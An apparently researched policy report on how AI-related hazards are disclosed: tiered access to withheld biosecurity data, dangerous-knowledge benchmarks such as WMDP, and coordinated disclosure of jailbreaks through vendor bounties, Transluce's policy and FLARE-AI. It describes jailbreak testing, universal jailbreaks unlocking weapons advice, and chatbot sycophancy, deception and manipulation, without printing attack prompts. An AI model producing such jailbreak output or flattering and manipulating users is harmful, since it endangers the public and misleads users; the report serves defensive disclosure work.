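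In the H5N1 dispute, nobody had managed to set up a way of showing withheld details only to those who needed them. This time Horvitz's group proposed a permanent system of controlled access, and IBBIS agreed to run it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how it works:

- An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
- A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
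- IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard. The lowest holds low-risk summaries, higher ones hold sensitive technical data, and the most sensitive material is the software that carries out the method.
- An approved applicant signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it, before receiving anything.
- IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger falls. Another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS closed.

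Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for storage and reviews permanently. The dangerous designs may need guarding for much longer than the few years a research grant lasts.

The tiers give scientists who want to understand the results different access from those who want to run the method. A reviewer checking the detection figures might need the list of variants and the software's decisions about each one, but not the code that produced them. This limits what each person could leak.

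AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) calls IBBIS a neutral third party, but its technical lead, Alexanian, co-wrote the study, and Microsoft paid for the endowment. IBBIS is still more independent than the study's authors would be if they answered requests themselves. However, a scientist who suspected that the study was wrong would have to ask an organization with ties to its authors for the evidence. The system would be more convincing if the reviewers had no connection with the study and refused applicants could appeal to someone else.

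### Publishing tests of dangerous knowledge

AI developers need to know how much their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The most direct test is to ask the models dangerous questions, but a list of good questions with correct answers could itself help an attacker.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a test that uses substitutes for knowledge an attacker could use directly. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that is close to what an attacker would need, or that an attacker would need to learn first, and then removed the questions they considered too sensitive. Anyone can download the rest. Li and colleagues also used the questions to test a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and other researchers can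 use them to test their own methods.

The WMDP questions are now of little use for measuring the best models. GPT-4 already answered about four in five of the biology questions correctly in 2024, which leaves little room to tell later models apart.

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, is much harder. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical laboratory problems that virologists usually learn to solve through experience. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Götting and colleagues published these scores and described how they built the test, but restricted access to the questions. The restriction keeps the answers from attackers and makes the questions less likely to end up in a model's training data, which would inflate the model's score.

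AI companies release even less about many of their own tests. They report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use the model without its safeguards scored 63%. The card gives the scores and outlines the set-up, but it omits the plans and the guide used to grade them. OpenAI's cards have likewise included scores on both public tests and questions that the company keeps private.

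These choices leave outsiders with different things to check.

| What is public | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy questions and answers, as in WMDP | Every score and every answer | That a score on the milder questions reflects dangerous knowledge |
| Scores and a description, with the questions restricted, as in the Virology Capabilities Test | How models compare on the same test; with approved access, the questions too | For most readers, that the questions are fair and the answers correct |
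| Scores and an outline of the task, as in a system card | The arithmetic, and whether the company's conclusion fits its stated threshold | The task, the marking and the choice of participants |

The loss matters most when a company uses a test to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a trial finds little uplift because the task was too easy and people without the model already did well. Readers may notice this if they see both groups' scores, but not if they see only the difference. Companies can therefore make system cards much easier to check, without including anything more dangerous, by always reporting each group's size, score and spread of results.

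The marking guide is harder to release, because a list of what makes a good weapons plan is a set of instructions. A company could show it to outside experts in confidence. It could also publish a hash of the guide before the trial, so the experts could confirm that nobody rewrote it after seeing the results. Outsiders who test a model's biological safeguards for a bug bounty could sometimes provide information the company withholds, but they may have signed non-disclosure terms.

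### Tiers for biological data and AI tools

Controlling who sees a paper has little effect if an AI model can supply the same knowledge. Some developers therefore exclude data about dangerous viruses when they train their biological models. This safeguard works poorly for an open-weight model if the excluded data are public. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users have already undone it in one family of models through further training.

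Several groups have responded by proposing controls on the data. In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels in *Science*, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when handling different germs. A dataset's level would depend on how much the data could help a model gain dangerous abilities, and would determine who may use it.

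In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026), a policy fellow at the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, proposes managed access to American biological data for a different reason. He argues that the data sit in separate collections that do not work together, which holds back both science and security. Managed access could increase sharing of datasets that their owners would otherwise keep closed.

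Any such system would have gaps. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that private organizations do not have to deposit the data they fund in national repositories and are responsible for securing it themselves. A rule covering only those repositories would miss this data. It also would not restrict copies that people have already downloaded, so tiers can protect new data better than existing data.

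Other proposals would control access to the AI tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends tiered access. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organization. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a three-tier system for checking users, modeled on the rules that make banks verify their customers to prevent money laundering. They argue that filtering a model's answers works poorly for biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. Wittmann made the same argument on the Microsoft podcast. A person can look at a picture and see that a model should not have produced it, but cannot do this with a protein sequence.

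If the content does not reveal the danger, the user's identity and purpose matter more. This differs from testing a jailbreak prompt, where a research team can read the answers and ask an expert to assess them. Judging the user also depends much more on the people who decide which users are legitimate.

### Researchers without connections

The main objection to all of these systems is that they favour scientists who already belong to well-known institutions. OpenAI, for example, lets some life scientists get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but only through "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company. Applications go through an account representative, which a scientist whose university is not a customer does not have.

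Access rules also delay research. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, the form for using restricted keywords or sequences on its biology platform, states that a review may take up to 30 days. That delay could matter a great deal to someone trying to understand an outbreak, though it makes little difference to a long study.

Security rules can also cover more data than they need to. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (2026) describes a neuroscientist, Andrew Lynn, who wanted brain scans and questionnaires from a large study of American children. He did not plan to use the study's genomic data, which new security rules protected, but he would soon have needed specially secured servers anyway because the study applied the requirement to all of its data. Those rules protect sensitive human data and are unrelated to weapons,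 but a biosecurity tier that covered whole collections would also restrict data that doesn't need protection.

Supporters reply that managed access exists to avoid this. Under full secrecy, only the authors' friends and colleagues see the withheld material, whereas a system like the one at IBBIS lets a stranger apply and requires a committee to consider the request by stated criteria. Microsoft says this lets other scientists replicate and extend the Paraphrase Project.

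The reply is only partly convincing, because IBBIS asks about affiliation, among other things. An independent researcher, or one at a small institution in a country the committee knows little about, may find it harder to show that they are a legitimate scientist than a graduate student at a famous university, who can do so easily. A committee could reduce the problem by accepting a publication record or a reference from another scientist in place of a well-known employer, and by setting easier requirements for the lower tiers.

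Another obstacle is that few academic laboratories can afford to run a permanent access service, and doing so brings a scientist much less credit than publishing a dataset or a tool. If every team had to build its own, many would probably publish everything or nothing. Funders or journals could pay for a shared service, which would give these teams a practical alternative.

The Paraphrase Project suggests that whether restriction slows defence depends on who the defenders are. The consortium's members heard about the flaw and the patches months before the public, so the companies with the most urgent need did not have to wait for the *Science* article. A DNA company outside the consortium may have had to wait for the preprint. Scientists who might have suggested a better kind of screening also had to wait. Casadevall praised the project but asked Michigan Public what other vulnerabilities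 remained unknown, and a small confidential group is less likely to find those than a whole field.

The acceptable delay depends partly on how many attackers there are. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience and a co-author of the project, said Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He thought the number of people really trying to misuse the technology "may be very close to zero". The referrals include only orders that Twist found suspicious enough to report, and screening may deter people from trying. If he is right, restriction prevents very little harm in most years, and the argument for it depends on the rare case in which one person could kill a great many others.

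Other protections can help managed access prevent that case. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is building managed access into an AI system for pandemic preparedness, along with data security, limits on the AI models and monitoring for misuse. With other protections in place, a committee can risk approving more applicants it has doubts about. Outsiders can tell whether committees do so only if the committees publish how many people apply, where the applicants work, how many are refused and how long the decisions take.

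## Who is told first when a deployed AI model has an exploitable flaw?

Unlike a toxic molecule, a jailbreak usually has a vendor to notify, and a researcher who finds one would normally tell that vendor before the public. This is often harder with AI models than with other software because several vendors may share a flaw, some vendors have no proper reporting channel, and some flaws mainly endanger users who could protect themselves if they knew.

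### From confirming a jailbreak to publishing it

The fictional team with the four chatbots should confirm its jailbreak with as little harmful output as possible. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers flaws in the company's websites and computer systems, researchers agree to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. The same rule makes sense for jailbreaks. The team saved several hundred harmful answers, which help it measure success rates, but a vendor can confirm the flaw from a handful of answers on different subjects.

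In many countries it is a crime to possess sexual images of children for any reason, so a researcher who attaches one to a flaw report as evidence may be breaking the law. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only one, the AI Incident Database, gave reporters guidance on such images.

The team then has to find out where each vendor wants the report sent. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about existing reporting channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The team should read a channel's terms before using it, because some programmes forbid participants from publishing what they submit.

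A flaw report should let the developer reproduce the jailbreak. A developer may offer several versions of a model through its own website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, the version, the access route and the reporter's location, which can matter under local law. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. The researchers should also state how many attempts they made, because a model may refuse a prompt several times before it answers. They can black out most of each harmful answer, since the developer can generate the rest itself.

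Each of the four vendors needs its own report. Organizations that receive reports do not pass them on by default, according to Longpre and colleagues, and Anthropic asks researchers to report a shared flaw separately to every affected company. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about jailbreaks, but AI Frontiers had to ask for figures on how much they use it, so a researcher can't rely on it to warn everyone. For the open-weight chatbot, the team should also tell companies that host the model for others, so they can filter their own copies.

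Sending all the reports on the same day prevents one vendor's announcement from catching another unprepared. Each report should include the date the team plans to publish. Anthropic asks reporters to include their publication plans and says it wants only to coordinate the timing. If one vendor needs more time, the team could publish a general warning on the agreed date and explain why the safeguards fail only once that vendor is ready.

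When a vendor says it has fixed the flaw, the team should test again, using reworded prompts and every access route. A few failed attempts are weak evidence that the fix works. If 20 attempts all fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence and assuming the attempts are independent. If 300 attempts all fail, it is probably below 1%.

The published paper should give the date the team notified each vendor, the vendor's response and the retest results. Readers can then see which companies acted and how quickly.

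### Transluce's disclosure policy

Transluce is a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI systems. Under version 1.0 of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026), it generally reports security vulnerabilities to the developer first and handles behavioural flaws case by case.

A reproducible flaw counts as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- The flaw is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
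- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful uplift.
- A specific technical fix exists, and it is feasible to make.

Ordinary software flaws usually qualify. Transluce also includes what it calls a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards. These are the most severe ones, which either unlock help with something like cyberattacks or biological weapons or, like universal jailbreaks, are so broad that someone could use them for such purposes. Transluce treats most other problems with models as behavioural flaws, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), manipulation, deception, hate speech and a model's awareness that someone is testing it.

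The condition about a fix is hard to apply to jailbreaks, which vendors can often reduce but not eliminate. AI Frontiers reports that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If Google is right, few jailbreaks would meet Transluce's third condition. AI Frontiers disagrees with Google, pointing to methods that let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks, which suggests that it would accept a fix that works well but isn't perfect.

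For security vulnerabilities in products that are already public, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days of notifying the developer. CERT used to give software vendors 45 days. Transluce will agree to an extension only if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. If the flaw may affect other AI systems, Transluce may also send details to those systems' developers and the platforms that host them.

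Timing is harder when two vendors' products share a flaw. Suppose the same jailbreak works on Vendor A's and Vendor B's products, and the fictional team adopts the 60-day limit but tells A on 1 March and B on 1 April. Publishing at A's deadline, 30 April, would leave B only 29 days. If the team had told both vendors on 1 March, each would have had the full 60 days.

Applied to four invented findings, the policy would probably work as follows.

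| Finding | Who learns of it, and when |
|---|---|
| An outsider can read other users' conversations with a chatbot | The developer first, then the public, generally within 60 days |
| A universal jailbreak unlocks biological weapons advice from a chatbot on the vendor's servers | The developer first, then the public within 60 days, without the dangerous details |
| The same jailbreak works on an open-weight model | The developer and hosting platforms may receive the details, and the public only a general account |
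| A chatbot encourages users to make bad financial decisions | Transluce decides case by case, and may tell everyone at once |

Under an exception for information hazards, Transluce may withhold anything that would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit if published, such as specific details that help people produce chemical or biological weapons. It considers withholding especially important when nobody can feasibly patch the flaw, as with open-weight models. The exception has no time limit, so the details could stay private permanently.

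As another exception, Transluce may keep back some attack prompts to check whether a fix works, though it tries to provide representative examples that others can reproduce. Suppose a team has 50 prompts and sends the vendor 40. After the fix, all 40 fail, but eight of the other ten still succeed. The vendor has evidently blocked particular wordings without fixing the underlying weakness. If it had received all 50 prompts, they might all have failed in the retest. The team should send the remaining ten after the retest so the vendor can study them.

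The UK's AI Security Institute summarizes a similar argument from its Canadian counterpart, which favours as much transparency as possible. The Canadian institute would still have evaluators withhold some dangerous datasets and insights into jailbreaks, partly to prevent misuse and to keep test material out of models' training data.

Transluce may also skip advance notice for an uncooperative vendor, one that has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives vendors a reason to treat researchers well, but a vendor's customers may suffer for its behaviour if Transluce publishes before a fix is ready. The exception is also of limited use for a universal jailbreak. If three of the four affected vendors cooperate, the team has to delay publication for them anyway, and telling the fourth would protect its users with little downside.

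The policy's remaining exceptions cover private information about people, which Transluce may redact, and evaluations under binding agreements. A vendor that gives Transluce special access may require terms that conflict with the policy. Transluce says it will try to follow the policy's spirit in such cases.

### When a vendor should not hear first

Telling the developer first can be the wrong choice for a behavioural flaw because users don't learn about it in the meantime. Transluce considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during a reasonable notice period, and whether keeping the flaw private would help or harm the public. It gives the example of consumers who could choose a safer product if they knew about the flaw.

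When a chatbot flatters people or worsens their mental health without any prompting, attackers would add almost no harm (A). Under the inequality B > (1 − p) × A, even a modest benefit to users (B) then justifies publishing at once.

Suppose a chatbot encourages delusions and seriously harms five users a day, and a public warning would let one in five of them avoid the harm. Over a 60-day embargo, 60 people would be harmed whom a warning would have protected. The embargo would be worthwhile only if telling the vendor privately first led to a better or faster fix that spared more than 60 other people. This is unlikely if a public report would also alert the vendor and put it under more pressure to act.

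Researchers still have reasons to contact the vendor. It may be able to show that they made a mistake, such as testing a version nobody uses any more. A few days' notice would allow this without making publication depend on a fix. Behavioural flaws can also sometimes help malicious people. Transluce's category includes extremism and the sexual grooming of minors, and an abuser could learn from a detailed report on a chatbot's failures in these areas which product to use and what to type. Researchers could warn parents about the product while leaving out the conversations that produced the failure.

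Transluce relies heavily on its own judgement, so a vendor cannot be sure in advance whether it will be notified, and two evaluators might treat the same flaw differently. A fixed rule would be more predictable, but it would apply the same delay to a chatbot that flatters users as to a universal jailbreak.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with the AEF-1 standard (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote AEF-1 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations, and version 1 dates from December 2025.

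*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the Forum, including Transluce, the evaluation group METR and the research organization RAND. It adds that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. Transluce is therefore following a rule it helped create, but the requirement is still useful because if an evaluator publishes its policy before it finds a flaw, outsiders can later check whether it treated one vendor more gently than others.

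Evaluators may be tempted to grant a vendor a generous extension or describe a serious flaw as minor if they have ties to the vendor or need future access to its models. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. The standard's checklist covers whether staff currently work for the vendor or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are negotiating for a job. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a vendor from using future access as leverage. A public limit such as Transluce's 60 days makes a long extension easier to notice, but does not stop an evaluator from understating how serious a flaw is.

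### Which vendors accept jailbreak reports

Anthropic has several channels for reporting jailbreaks, and their terms depend on what the jailbreak unlocks. When it announced its severity scale, Anthropic said it takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through an open programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Finders may tell other affected vendors, and may publish the jailbreak after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

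By contrast, Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks requires researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Once accepted, they receive free access to a model with the current safeguards. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has resolved it.

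There is good reason to keep the programme's biological questions and answers private, even after a fix. But that reason does not apply to a general statement that someone found a universal jailbreak and Anthropic blocked it. AI Frontiers suggests that outside pressure explains the difference between the programmes, because Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government restricted access to Fable 5.

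AI Frontiers also overstates the case, at least for Anthropic, when it claims that a researcher who stays outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak directly to developers. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), a help page from March, links to a form where anyone can report a universal jailbreak that reveals information about biological threats. The page offers no payment and gives no response time. Anthropic also accepts reports of jailbreaks on any subject by email, although its disclosure policy does not cover adversarial testing of its models.

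The table compares the main channels. The details for the other vendors come from AI Frontiers and from Longpre and colleagues.

| Vendor | Channel for jailbreaks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Open programme | Covers Fable 5 and pays nothing |
| Anthropic, biology | Closed bounty and a public form | Bounty participants need permission to publish; the form is for universal jailbreaks |
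| Anthropic, other subjects | Email | Falls outside the main disclosure policy |
| OpenAI | Closed bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, and a general form for reporting content | Bounty participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Feedback button and a form for legal complaints | No way to describe the method behind the jailbreak |
| Meta | No specific channel | Excludes jailbreaks from vulnerability reporting |
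| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email | Excludes model issues from its bounty |

Google recognizes four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three as vulnerabilities in its programme, and it directs people who want to report harmful content elsewhere. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted from December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, at least 30 days after the fix. A jailbreak that only produces harmful text would not qualify, because it falls outside the programme.

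A flaw reported to a developer's email address may get no personal reply. Rich Barton-Cooper, one of the two writers of the AI Frontiers article, reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. His co-writer, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and says that even he has needed personal contacts to get attention for findings. Both men have a stake in how developers treat people who report jailbreaks, but they also have direct experience of the reporting channels.

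Software security offers a standard for comparison. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes advice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four allied authorities. They tell vendors to acknowledge reports quickly, ideally within two or three business days, and to keep security reports out of customer support, where staff may overlook them. Anthropic's disclosure policy promises an acknowledgement within three business days. Google's feedback button doesn't confirm that a report has arrived, so it is much closer to customer support than to a security reporting channel.

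CISA had recently made similar mistakes. In May 2026 a researcher found the agency's internal access keys in a public code repository. Nine of his emails went unanswered, and the warning finally reached CISA through a journalist.

### Attempts to build a shared reporting system

If four vendors have four different reporting channels, a conscientious researcher has to learn four sets of rules. Several groups have therefore tried to give AI the common reporting system that software has. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, an early attempt to extend coordinated disclosure beyond security vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues later drew partly on this work for a broad definition of a flaw, which includes any behaviour that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so a flaw doesn't need an attacker.

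In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on outside evaluations of AI. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers wanted legal protection for evaluators, more standardized processes and a shared vocabulary. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence warned that lessons from software would apply only partly to AI, because it is hard to identify exactly how an AI system causes harm.

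*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, vendor programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a way to distribute each report to everyone it affects. HackerOne contributed to the paper and presented it as an adaptation of software security methods. The company sells bug bounty services, so it stands to gain if vendors adopt these methods.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute also considered how to adapt software practice, and set out principles for vendors in *From bugs to bypasses* (2025). The principles distinguish bounty programmes, which pay for reports of safeguard bypasses, from disclosure programmes, which accept them without payment. Professional Security reports that the principles draw partly on the institute's experience judging a public contest in which people attacked AI agents.

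The NCSC and the institute hoped such programmes would keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* also reports their warning that sorting and managing submissions could take considerable work. They advised vendors to have good basic security first, since a company that cannot handle the submissions may mishandle dangerous material. This is a good reason to prepare before opening a reporting channel, but it does not excuse a large AI company from having one.

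**In 2026, Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a working tool for sending one flaw report to several recipients.** To design it, they compared the 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough information to act. Existing forms ranged from 7 fields (one of OpenAI's) to 53 (one from the research organization MITRE). Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

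FLARE-AI's form has eight steps. Reporters first classify the problem, including whether it has already caused harm, and their answers determine which questions appear next. The form has 17 to 30 fields, depending on the case, but only six are required. The questions cover the affected system, the flaw and how to reproduce it, and its possible effects. The form also includes guidance on sexual images of children.

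The tool then produces a machine-readable report in a standard format. The reporter can download it without sending it to anyone, or send it to developers, coordinators and public databases of AI incidents. Longpre and colleagues developed the tool with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, CERT/CC and the AI platform Hugging Face, among others.

AI Frontiers reports that FLARE-AI can send submissions directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. This is particularly useful for a universal jailbreak, because CERT/CC accepts reports about any vendor's system and has contacted several companies about one flaw before, as it did with the two jailbreaks it announced in April 2025. A researcher without contacts at the affected vendors could give CERT/CC one report and ask for help reaching all of them.

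A researcher who sends the same report to vendors and public incident databases could publish a jailbreak prompt by accident. Vendors need the full prompt to reproduce the jailbreak, but the databases do not. It would be safer to prepare one version for the vendors and CERT/CC, and another without operational content for the databases.

FLARE-AI can deliver a report but cannot make a vendor respond. AI Frontiers therefore proposes an independent clearinghouse that would also judge how serious each jailbreak is, notify all affected vendors and relevant government bodies at the same time, and coordinate a limited embargo. Participating vendors would pay for bounties, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each vendor took to fix its models.

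The US government has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for flaws that AI models find in ordinary software. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes how Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and passes the flaws on through a platform run by CERT/CC's parent institute. A jailbreak is a flaw in the AI model itself, so a researcher who finds one still has to work out which vendors to tell and which of their channels to use.

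## What goes wrong when a vendor or a government controls disclosure?

A researcher who submits a jailbreak to a vendor's bounty programme often gives up the right to publish it. The vendor then decides how serious the jailbreak is, when to fix it and who else may hear about it. A government can also take control, as happened in June 2026, when a private report about one AI model led the US government to impose export controls and the model went offline for every user.

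### Agreements that outlast the fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that AI bounties require researchers to stay silent, as coordinated disclosure does, but have dropped the time limit on that silence. The biological bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic both require a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers every prompt, model answer, finding and message. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, but still required participants to sign an agreement.

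The prompts and answers from such a test are operational content, and few people would want them published. A finding, such as how long the safeguards stayed broken, usually isn't operational, but participants need permission to publish that too. Anthropic, the vendor, is free to use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

The agreements also make it harder to warn other vendors. According to AI Frontiers, it is legally unclear whether a participant may report the same jailbreak to a second company whose model it defeats. If the fictional team with the four chatbots joined one vendor's bounty, it might no longer be allowed to tell the other three, so it should get written permission to do so before it signs.

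Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who found that non-disclosure agreements were also spreading through software companies' ordinary bug bounties and weakening coordinated disclosure. They quote Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when the finder might not be paid.

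Strict terms may drive away the people a bounty is meant to attract. Some jailbreakers post their prompts on social media instead, where attackers can copy them before any vendor responds. The evidence that skilled testers are staying away is thin, because it consists mainly of critical comments on the forum Hacker News. One commenter expressed interest in the subject but wrote that signing an agreement was "a lot to ask".

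### Why vendors want confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the main reason for confidentiality, which is that an attacker could use a jailbreak published before it was fixed. Anthropic's terms also protect its test questions, the details of its classifiers and information about the models being tested. The company sometimes uses the programme to test classifiers before launch, so participants may learn about unreleased products. Someone who knew exactly how a classifier worked could also look for ways around it.

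A prompt can remain dangerous after one company blocks it, because it may still work on another company's model. That is a reason to keep the prompt private, but not a reason to withhold the fact that the first company took three weeks to block it.

### Private grades and unanswered reports

Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide how much a biological jailbreak is worth. AI Frontiers objects that vendors grade reports about their own products by criteria outsiders cannot see, and that a finding one vendor treats as critical might hardly interest another. Vendors also have a motive to grade low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

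Gleave reports that even when developers listen to FAR.AI, they dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Those grades cover much more than how the companies handle jailbreak reports.

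Some reports get only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI did. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI. OpenAI later withdrew its support, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start.

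This evidence shows that at least one company cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it. Reports could also go unanswered because a safety team is overworked. Ignoring them is also a doubtful legal strategy, because the researcher has a copy of the email and could use it to show that they warned the company.

### The proposed remedies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask vendors to make several changes now:

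- **Narrower agreements.** Vendors would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also tell governments and other affected vendors.
- **Public rubrics.** An expert in the field should be able to tell from the published criteria whether a jailbreak counts as severe. A researcher who disagreed with the grade could ideally appeal to an independent expert. If the vendor overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve this, and the vendor would publish how often it happened.
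- **Permanent channels for many kinds of harm.** Researchers could report jailbreaks all year instead of during short contests on narrow subjects.
- **Regular sharing between vendors.** Companies would exchange data on jailbreaks and on the defences that work against them.

The narrower agreement is the easiest of these to defend because it restricts operational content but not findings. It would cause vendors some embarrassment but give attackers little help. Detailed biology rubrics are as risky to publish as the marking guides for weapons trials, so a vendor could publish general criteria and show the details only to the independent expert.

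OpenAI and Anthropic have partly met the request for permanent channels by accepting applications for their biological bounties continuously, but both companies still choose who takes part.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to handle jailbreak reports. It would check who is submitting reports, hire outside specialists to judge whether a model's answers are really dangerous, host shared datasets for training filters, and publicly credit the finders after the embargo ended. They base the idea on CERT/CC, where no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

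A clearinghouse would bring its own problems. It would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, making it an attractive target for thieves. Participating vendors would fund the bounties, so it would need rules to stop them from influencing the grades. It would also notify government bodies at the same time as vendors, and the Fable 5 case shows how much depends on what a government does with an early report.

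### Legal risk and safe harbour

Testing a chatbot for dangerous answers usually breaks its vendor's rules, because the rules forbid asking for such answers. The vendor can respond by closing the researcher's account or taking legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take either step against people who test their models in good faith.

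The proposal called for a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed the vendor's disclosure policy, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Unlike search engines, leading AI models require an account, so a ban can end a researcher's work on a model. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

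Longpre and colleagues described how this uncertainty affected publication. Some researchers shared their findings only with a few personal contacts, others delayed publishing the most sensitive results, and some chose milder subjects because they feared the reaction to more serious ones. These observations came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common such experiences were.

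Attackers must not be able to abuse a safe harbour by claiming that they were doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted universities or non-profits, rather than the vendor, decide whose accounts deserve protection. Alternatively, vendors could offer a clear appeals process to researchers whose accounts they had suspended. Researchers without an institution could use it, but only after they had been suspended.

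Government policy also gives researchers some protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing for security flaws, which may not include getting a chatbot to produce hate speech. It also doesn't stop a vendor from suing a researcher or closing their account.

Vendors now offer researchers partial protection, depending on which channel they use. Anthropic gives people accepted into its biological bounty a version of the model for authorized testing, which works much like a technical safe harbour, but only for those the company selects. Under its Responsible Disclosure Policy, Anthropic welcomes good-faith researchers, but the policy does not cover adversarial testing of its models. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. The bounty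 excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

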